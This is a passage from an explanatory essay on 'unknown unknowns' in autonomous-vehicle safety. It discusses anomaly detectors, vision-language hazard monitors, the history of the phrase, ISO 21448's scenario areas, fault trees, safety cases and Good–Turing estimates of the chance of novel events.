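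The narrower definition excludes much of what people would call an unknown unknown. The moon over Thule would count as an ordinary anomaly because it produced radar echoes unlike anything the designers had expected. The definition also includes faults in which no term is missing. The steering and turning variables both have names, but an assumption about how they are related fails.

Banerjee and Gupta show that existing detectors of anomalies in sensor data often score well because of two evaluation practices. The first, *point adjustment*, counts every time step of a fault as found if the detector flags any one of them. Suppose a fault lasts 100 steps and a detector flags only the last one, along with ten false alarms elsewhere. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 1 in 11, or 9%, and its recall, the share of faulty steps it found, is 1%. Point adjustment raises precision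 to 100 in 110, or 91%, and recall to 100%. In a moving car, an alarm that late might be useless. The second practice is to choose the alarm threshold using the labelled test data. With both practices, even simple methods that learned nothing could match or beat trained detectors.

Their own method, SPIE-AD, fits equations to the sensor data. Papernotes, in an unsigned summary of the paper, describes three stages:

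- During training, the software divides normal data into short windows. For each window it finds a differential equation with few terms that reproduces the signals, and stores the coefficients.
- During validation, it measures how well the coefficients from further normal windows agree with the stored ones. From this it calculates an interval that normal windows should fall into.
- During use, it fits an equation to each new window and raises an alarm if the agreement falls outside the interval.

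The interval is guaranteed to contain a normal window with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, if the fitted equation reproduces that window accurately enough. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee how many faults the method will catch.

Banerjee and Gupta built eight benchmarks whose training data contain ordinary anomalies but none of their unknown unknowns. Six are synthetic, covering drones, an F8 aircraft and automated insulin delivery, and two use real data. Papernotes gives results for six of the eight. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale to 100, without point adjustment:

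| Benchmark | SPIE-AD | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, synthetic (UAVEMA) | 96.5 | 36.0 |
| Drone, synthetic (UAVSimG) | 94.2 | 64.3 |
| Aircraft, synthetic (F8Stuck) | 92.0 | 80.3 |
| Insulin delivery, synthetic (AIDCartridge) | 91.5 | 13.8 |
| Blocked drug-delivery tube, real data | 70.0 | 57.9 |
| Epileptic seizures in brain recordings, real data | 69.0 | 33.1 |

The benchmarks use the definition the method was built for, so its lead on synthetic data is not surprising. The results on real data are more informative. A score of 70 could mean, for example, that three in ten alarms are false and that the method misses three in ten faulty steps. That is better than the alternatives, but far from the reliability a car or an insulin pump needs.

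The measure of agreement may also miss a new term in the equation. Papernotes gives the measure as the average inner product of the new coefficients with the stored ones, which means multiplying matching coefficients and adding up the results. Suppose normal data always fit the equation "acceleration = −2 × velocity", so the stored coefficient for velocity squared is 0. If a fault adds a drag term of −3 × velocity squared and leaves the rest unchanged, the agreement is (−2)(−2) + (0)(−3) = 4, the same as before. The score changes only if the fit also changes the old coefficients, which in practice it often would.

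This method would probably also miss a fallen load, at least until the car hit it, because the car's steering, speed and braking would still obey the same equations.

*Beyond a Single Signal* (2026), a study of a broader detector, includes tests with an added variable and tests with a changed mechanism. On one of its data sets, ten of the thirteen detectors each scored the same on both tests, to four decimal places. This may be because the new variable reached the detectors only through its effects on variables they already had. If so, an alarm could show that something had changed, but not whether the model needed a new number or a new term.

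### Models that can name the load

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, so their vocabulary is roughly that of everyday language. Such a model can describe timber lying across a lane even if the car's designers never thought of timber. Vision-language models are a type of foundation model, which is a large general-purpose model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, reports that foundation models can detect *covariate* shifts without training for the task. In these shifts, the inputs look different but the categories stay the same, as when snow covers a road. For detecting *semantic* shifts, where a new category appears, the review favours combining a foundation model with a generative one, because together they analyse the data from several perspectives.

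Engineers could connect such a model to the cruise-control agent with software that asks the model once a second whether anything in the lane could damage the car, and withdraws `safe` if so. The original agent's proof would still apply, because it holds for all sixteen combinations of beliefs in any order. The verified part of the car would then brake for timber without any new terms. But the proof doesn't cover how often the model's answer is right.

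At one question per second, a model that wrongly answers yes once in every 1,000 questions makes the car brake for nothing 3.6 times an hour. If the car meets a real load once in 1,000 hours, there are 3,600 false alarms for each real load. Requiring three yes answers in a row would almost eliminate false alarms if the errors were independent, but they usually aren't, because the shadow that misled the model in one frame is still there in the next. Waiting for three answers also takes at least two seconds, in which a car at 20 metres per second travels 40 metres.

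Missed detections are harder to measure. To show with 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than 1% of loads, testers would need 299 trials without a miss. The result would apply only to loads like those in the trials, which someone had to think of and put on a track or find in recordings. The guarantee for unknown insects has the same restriction, since future unknown insects must resemble past ones. The model's larger vocabulary gives a reason to hope that it does well on other loads, since it learned from far more objects than any test team could assemble, but nobody can derive a bound on its miss rate from that.

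The question the model is asked also limits what it can find. Asking "Could anything in the lane damage the car?" would not have led it to flag the woman beneath the Cruise robotaxi, who was no danger to the car and was out of view of a forward-facing camera. A broader question, such as "Is anything unusual happening?", covers more cases but causes more false alarms, because something unusual is happening on most city streets.

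Such a model is also less useful for signals that are not images. According to Papernotes, existing language-model methods can often handle only one signal, and methods that turn signals into pictures for a vision-language model need more computing power than many autonomous machines can carry.

Engineers can reduce the harm from a model's mistakes by letting it withdraw `safe` but never publish it. If the model misses a load, the car is then no worse off than without the model, provided that nobody has relaxed another safeguard because the model is there. The remaining drawback is unnecessary braking, which can cause a rear-end collision on a motorway.

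## How the two kinds relate to "unknown unknowns" in safety engineering

Long before engineers began to verify autonomous agents, they worried about hazards that nobody had thought of. They call such a hazard an *unknown unknown*, because the people responsible do not know that they are missing it. A *known unknown* is a gap they are aware of, such as the unmeasured friction of a road surface. Equating broken assumptions with known unknowns and missing terms with unknown unknowns is often wrong, because whether a hazard is known depends on what people are aware of, not on what the agent's model can express.

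### From defence contracts to Rumsfeld

The phrase spread through arguments about the cost of American weapons in the 1960s. *Adapting to Flexible Response*, a history of Pentagon procurement from the OSD Historical Office, describes a 1968 study for the Aerospace Industries Association. Hudson Drake, a participant from the manufacturer North American Rockwell, separated the technical problems a contractor knows about from "unanticipated unknowns". The contractor can estimate the cost of the known problems quite precisely, but nobody can estimate the cost of the others. Every project the association reviewed had needed substantial technical revisions during engineering development.

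In the same year, Lieutenant General William Bunker separated "known unknowns" from "unknown unknowns" in the development of complex weapons, and this wording lasted. Lighter (2011), in a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list titled *unknown unknowns*, cites a 1969 Senate hearing on the defence budget and notes that people were already shortening the phrase to "unk-unk". Gilbert Fitzhugh, who chaired a presidential panel on defence, told the Senate in 1971 that research engineers can plan for some unknowns from experience but always seem to meet surprises. Acquisition Talk's *You can’t place a price on an unknown* (2021) reprints his testimony. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase famous on 12 February 2002, when he used it to answer a question about the lack of evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction.

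The Pentagon history's example of an unanticipated unknown is the C-5A, a large transport aircraft. Brakes made of standard carbon or alloy steel proved inadequate, so the programme had to develop beryllium ones. The failure broke the assumption that steel was good enough, but an engineer could have described it in advance in ordinary terms, such as brake material and aircraft weight. A 1982 *New Yorker* article on the aerospace industry used the phrase for the metal fatigue that brought down de Havilland Comet airliners in the 1950s. Engineers had been studying metal fatigue for about a century by then, so this example doesn't involve a missing term either.

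Definitions of "unknown unknown" also differ in strictness. A Way with Words' dictionary entry for *unk-unk* defines it as something that nobody has imagined or could have imagined. A 2002 book by the engineer Alexander Kossiakoff, which A Way with Words quotes, includes any problem that engineers identify only during development. The C-5A's brakes fit Kossiakoff's definition but hardly the dictionary's. Banerjee and Gupta use the phrase more narrowly, for changes in a system's dynamics that don't change the distribution of its data.

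### Two planets and a third

Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, give unknown unknowns a place in a theory of models. The two researchers work at Bosch, a German engineering company, and write about driverless cars. They distinguish three kinds of uncertainty in the models that developers build:

- *Aleatory* uncertainty is randomness that a probabilistic model describes. For a given model, more data does not reduce it.
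- *Epistemic* uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that the developers are aware of, such as an imprecise parameter. More data can reduce it. Gansch and Adee equate it with the known unknown.
- *Ontological* uncertainty is complete ignorance, in the model, of a relevant aspect of the system. They equate it with the unknown unknown.

Their example is a universe containing only two planets, each a point with mass. Newton's laws predict every future position from the starting positions and velocities. An observer could also build a model without any physics by recording the planets' positions many times and working out how often each planet is in each region. A planet's position at a given moment is an aleatory uncertainty in that model but is not uncertain in the Newtonian one, so whether something counts as random depends partly on the chosen model.

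The observer's frequency estimates are imprecise because they come from a limited number of sightings. This epistemic uncertainty shrinks with each new sighting. The Newtonian model also has epistemic uncertainty if the planets are lumpy, because their pull on each other then depends on how their mass is distributed.

One day the planets stop moving as either model predicts because a third planet is pulling on them. Neither model has a term for the third planet, so the observer has to write new models. This corresponds to what Seshia calls uncertainty about variables.

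The observer notices the third planet only because it disturbs the two that the models describe, just as a hand tapping a bouncing ball changes its speed. The disturbance alone does not show what is missing. In 1846, astronomers found Neptune because Uranus was off its predicted course. Some astronomers later attributed a similar discrepancy in Mercury's orbit to another unseen planet, but no such planet exists, and Einstein's theory of gravity explained the discrepancy in 1915. Gansch and Adee acknowledge that the boundary between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurry and suggest, as a rule of thumb, that epistemic uncertainty concerns a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty its correctness. By that rule, Mercury's orbit was an ontological problem, although no object was missing.

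They also suggest measuring an observer's surprise by the *conditional entropy* of the system given the model,

H(S | M) = −Σ p(s, m) log₂ p(s | m)

This is the average number of bits still needed to specify the system's state s after learning the model's state m. It is zero if m always determines s. Calculating it requires a list of the possible states s. If the list leaves out third planets, the result doesn't account for them.

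Equating ontological uncertainty with unknown unknowns merges two conditions that can occur separately. Ontological uncertainty is defined by what a model lacks, whereas unknown unknowns are things people do not know they lack. In Gansch and Adee's own account of a development organisation, engineers have mental models, some of which they could not put into words, and only part of this knowledge reaches the organisation's codified models, such as its equations and diagrams. An engineer may therefore know about something that the codified model omits.

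Many researchers use only the aleatory and epistemic categories. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão et al., 2023) surveys mathematical models that combine the two. One type, the multiple-environment model, represents an agent that does not know which of several environments it is in, but all the environments share the same states and actions. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the safety process behind a BMW system that drives without the driver watching the road. According to the paper, engineers can quantify both kinds of uncertainty with probability theory. One of its examples of aleatory uncertainty is a pedestrian who appears in the lane. Engineers can give this event a probability because it is already on their list of events.

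### The four areas of ISO 21448

Car makers' main standard on the subject is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022). It covers hazards that arise even when nothing in the car is broken. An older series, ISO 26262, covers hardware and software faults and assumes that the intended behaviour is itself safe. ISO 21448 deals with *functional insufficiencies*, which are inadequate specifications and components that perform inadequately. A *triggering condition* is a feature of a driving scenario that turns an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour, such as low sun that blinds a camera. ISO lists the 2022 edition as due for revision.

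The standard sorts scenarios into four areas:

- Area 1: known and not hazardous
- Area 2: known and hazardous
- Area 3: unknown and hazardous
- Area 4: unknown and not hazardous

Engineers try to shrink areas 2 and 3. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) shows how a scenario moves out of them. The framework encodes obstacle layouts in JSON and runs a navigation program through them in a simulator. If a layout makes the program violate a safety boundary, the framework flags an area 3 scenario. The scenario then moves to area 2 because the safety engineers know about it, and to area 1 once they have reduced its risk to an acceptable level.

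This procedure can discover a dangerous arrangement that nobody had imagined, such as a particular mix of clutter and a narrow passage. But it only tries layouts that the file format can describe, so it can't discover an object the format can't represent. The same applies to constrained random testing, which an annex to the test scenario standard ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022) covers as a way to identify unknown critical scenarios.

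ISO's areas do not separate these two types of unknown, because neither of the questions that define the areas is about what a model can express. A burst tyre that the engineers deliberately left out of the cruise-control model is a known scenario even though the model cannot express it, and an unforeseen sequence of the model's ten events is an unknown scenario even though the model can.

### Known to people, expressible in the model

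The two kinds of novelty differ in whether the model can express the event, whereas "unknown unknowns" are events the designers haven't thought of. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Designers have thought of it | Designers have not thought of it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can express it | The driver accelerates while the road is unsafe | The car reaches the speed limit before the driver has touched the accelerator |
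| The model has no term for it | Rain, potholes, or a tree falling across the road | A person underneath the car, for software that places every impact on one of four sides |

Ferrando and colleagues wrote a constraint against the unsafe acceleration and then tested a driver who broke it, so they clearly anticipated it. They apparently did not notice that their other constraint fails when the agent reaches the speed limit by itself. The model has a term for every event on such a journey, and the monitor would report an error, so this failure is a broken assumption as well as an unknown unknown.

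A falling tree, by contrast, is a known hazard that the cruise-control model has no term for. The definitions in ISO 21448 give a tree falling on a street 50 metres ahead of a vehicle as an example of an "event", so anyone who has read them knows of the hazard.

Designers may leave a term out of a model on purpose, as Seshia did when he replaced the road surface with a constant braking distance, or forget it, as the builders of the radar at Thule apparently forgot the moon. Rumsfeld later described an *unknown known* as something you know without knowing that you know it, which fits the builders' mistake quite well.

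Any written example of an unknown unknown is already known to whoever wrote it down. As far as the record shows, the people who wrote Cruise's collision software did not foresee a person underneath the car before October 2023, but tramway engineers have fitted guards to keep people from going under the wheels for more than a century. In the discussion of Lighter's post, the lexicographer David Barnhart remarked that what is unknown to one group may not be unknown to another. An engineer looking for missing terms can therefore start by asking people who run other kinds of vehicle.

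A single incident can also belong in more than one cell. The model can represent the rover's mast failing to open, and Ferrando and colleagues foresaw that failure. But if dust in the hinge caused it, the model has no term for the cause, and perhaps nobody had thought of it.

The two questions matter at different times. While the machine is running, what the monitor reports depends only on the model. It will report the unforeseen journey but not the pothole, which every engineer on the project could have described. Before release, the designers' knowledge matters too, because they can take precautions against a pothole without adding a term for it to the software.

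### Searching for combinations and limiting the road

When designers have thought of a hazard and the model can express it, they can write an assumption, monitor it and prepare a fallback. Formal verification helps most with combinations of events that the model can express but nobody has thought of. The cruise-control agent's model checker tries all sixteen sets of beliefs in every order, including orders that no engineer would think to test. A counterexample makes an unknown hazard known, and a successful proof shows that none of the unforeseen combinations violates the property.

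Designers who know that their model lacks a term can add it, choose a coarser term that covers it, or keep the machine away from the hazard. They can also overlook the hazard at the next stage. Werling and colleagues point out that engineers who follow ISO 26262 assess hazards from potholes only if the product definition includes a requirement about them, such as adapting the speed to the road. Without that requirement, no later step will produce a safety mechanism for potholes, because the process covers only departures from the specified behaviour.

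Keeping the machine away means restricting its *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it is meant to drive. The BMW system works only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. This restriction also helps with hazards nobody has listed. Staying on motorways removes tram lines, zebra crossings, children's football games and anything else found only in towns. The low speed helps with the remaining hazards. At the braking rate in Seshia's motorway example, a car stops in 28 metres from 60 kilometres per hour and in 130 metres from 130 kilometres per hour. A fallen load is easier to avoid at the lower speed, whatever it is, provided something makes the car brake.

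Gansch and Adee call such restrictions *uncertainty prevention* and recommend prioritizing them because they remove the need for other measures. Their other three categories are removal, tolerance and forecasting. Removal includes safety analysis during development and observation of cars on the road. Tolerance includes redundant sensors with overlapping fields of view. Forecasting means estimating the remaining uncertainty before a company decides whether to release a product.

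### Hazards that nobody has listed

*Fault tree* analysis, a widely used safety method, can find missing terms because it starts from the harm. Analysts write an undesired event at the top of the tree and repeatedly ask what could cause it. Suppose the top event is "the car hits something while the agent believes `safe`". One branch is that a gap closed faster than the abstraction engine could update. Another is that the car hit a type of object the engine does not track. Analysts reach this second branch without thinking of specific objects such as a load, a deer or a mattress, and it prompts them to ask which types the engine tracks.

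Gansch and Adee consider ordinary fault trees too rigid for autonomous cars because each cause in them either produces its effect or does not. They propose a network of probabilities combined with *evidence theory*, which lets an analyst assign probability to a set of possible causes without dividing it among them. The analyst can then record ignorance, but the method provides no way to find out how much there is.

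They also doubt that tolerance can do much about ontological uncertainty, because developers can only build into a system what they know. This seems too pessimistic for crude mechanisms, such as the limit Werling and colleagues describe on how hard a lane-keeping system may steer. The limiter needs no information about the road, so it prevents extreme steering from any cause, including unforeseen ones. But it makes the car safe only because a driver can correct the milder errors that remain. If the driver is not watching, those errors need another safeguard, which will probably depend on perception.

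After release, engineers can look in the field for things the model has no terms for, which Gansch and Adee consider the better method for this kind of uncertainty. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added a clause on the period after customers start using the system. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that a company has to keep monitoring the system, including checking whether the estimate of remaining risk it made at release was accurate.

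UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped to write, ties this monitoring to a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers attach measurements called safety performance indicators to the argument's claims. If a safety case claims that the car detects almost every solid object in its lane, an indicator might count how often the car hits an object it had not reported. If the count passes its limit, the claim is false, and the engineers learn this before they know what the objects were. The indicator works even when the model has no term for an object, because "an object that the car had not reported" is a broad description and because the evidence comes from people or impact sensors instead of the abstraction engine. However, someone may be hurt before the indicator reveals the problem.

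### Calculating risk from components

Many companies also want to quantify the remaining risk before release. Testing the whole car to measure its failure rate would take a large fleet many years. Werling and colleagues call this problem the "Approval Trap". They instead measure components separately and combine the results.

In their introductory example, a camera, a laser scanner and a radar look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of the three detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. A sensor with k misses gets an estimated failure probability of (k + 1)/1,002, so even the sensor that never failed gets 1/1,002. The car fails to brake if at least two sensors fail, and if their failures are independent, the probability of that is

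p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the whole system would take about 100,000 stops without a failure to support the same estimate, so the calculation reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is of a kind that all three sensors miss. The true failure probability is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the estimate. A test of 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal this, because it has about a 90% chance of including none of that kind. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, and their framework includes a separate analysis of dependent failures. But the analysts still need data from such encounters or a reason to suspect that they occur.

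Werling and colleagues criticise ISO 21448 for being vague about how to derive the performance that each component needs from an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle. Their framework provides a way to do this for hazards that the engineers have identified, but it does not estimate how many they have missed.

### The chance that the next event is new

Field logs can supply an estimate of that. Alan Turing devised the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose reviewers have sorted 10,000 logged events into types, and 37 of the types appear exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next event is of a type not yet in the log is the number of types seen once, n₁, divided by the number of events, n:

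n₁/n = 37/10,000 = 0.37%

If the reviewers remove one event from the log, its type will be missing from the remaining 9,999 only if that type appeared exactly once. If they do this for every event in turn, 37 of the 10,000 will look new. The next event from the road is in nearly the same position as a removed one, so the reviewers should expect three or four of the next 1,000 events to belong to types not in the present log.

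The estimate may be wrong by chance, and a guaranteed limit on the error is much looser. David McAllester and Robert Schapire proved in 2000 that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chance of a new type is at most

n₁/n + (2√2 + √3) · √(ln(3/δ)/n)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the added margin is 9.2 percentage points. The guaranteed limit is 9.6%, or 26 times the estimate. The margin does not depend on n₁, so it would be just as large if no type had appeared only once. Shrinking it to 0.37 percentage points would take about 6.2 million events.

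The bound is loose because it holds for every possible distribution of types. A common approximation for large samples also uses n₂, the number of types seen exactly twice. It puts the standard error at

√(n₁ + 2n₂ − n₁²/n) / n

If 15 types appeared twice, this is 0.08 percentage points, and the 95% range is 0.21% to 0.53%. This range is probably closer to the truth, but it has no guarantee.

Both calculations assume that the log and the next event come from the same stable source. If a company that has logged 10,000 events in Phoenix starts driving in a city with snow and trams, its 0.37% figure no longer applies. Even in Phoenix, a software update can change which events the cars record.

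The events must also be independent. During San Francisco's power cut, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in a day. If dark signals were already a type in the log and the reviewers counted each one as a separate event, the estimate would fall to 37/17,000, or 0.22%, although the cars had learned nothing about any other hazard. Counting the power cut as one event would be more accurate.

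The log must contain enough for a person to recognise a new type. No reviewer could identify a fallen load from the cruise-control car's ten events, so the company has to keep camera and laser recordings, and someone has to look at them. The estimate also depends on how that person groups events into types. If 12 of the 37 single events involved different kinds of debris and the reviewer files them all under "debris", only 25 types appear once, and the estimate falls to 0.25%.

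A new type in such a log may be an unfamiliar combination of events that the model already describes, rather than something it has no terms for. The estimate therefore measures what the reviewers have not yet seen, and they have to examine each new type to determine whether the model can express it.

The estimate also does not measure severity. The 0.37% might consist entirely of oddly painted vans, or it might include a person underneath the car. ISO's example of an acceptance criterion is a rate of one accident per given number of kilometres, and converting the estimate into such a rate requires knowing how often a new type leads to an accident. Suppose a car logs one event per kilometre, so that it meets a new type about every 270 kilometres. There is then one such accident every 2.7 million kilometres if one new type in 10,000 causes an accident, or every 2,700 kilometres if one in ten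 does.

The 37 single events are the best available evidence about which figure is closer to the truth. If none of them caused an accident, and future new types resemble them, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 8% of new types will cause one. The rate could still be as high as about one accident every 3,500 kilometres, which is far too high for a public road.
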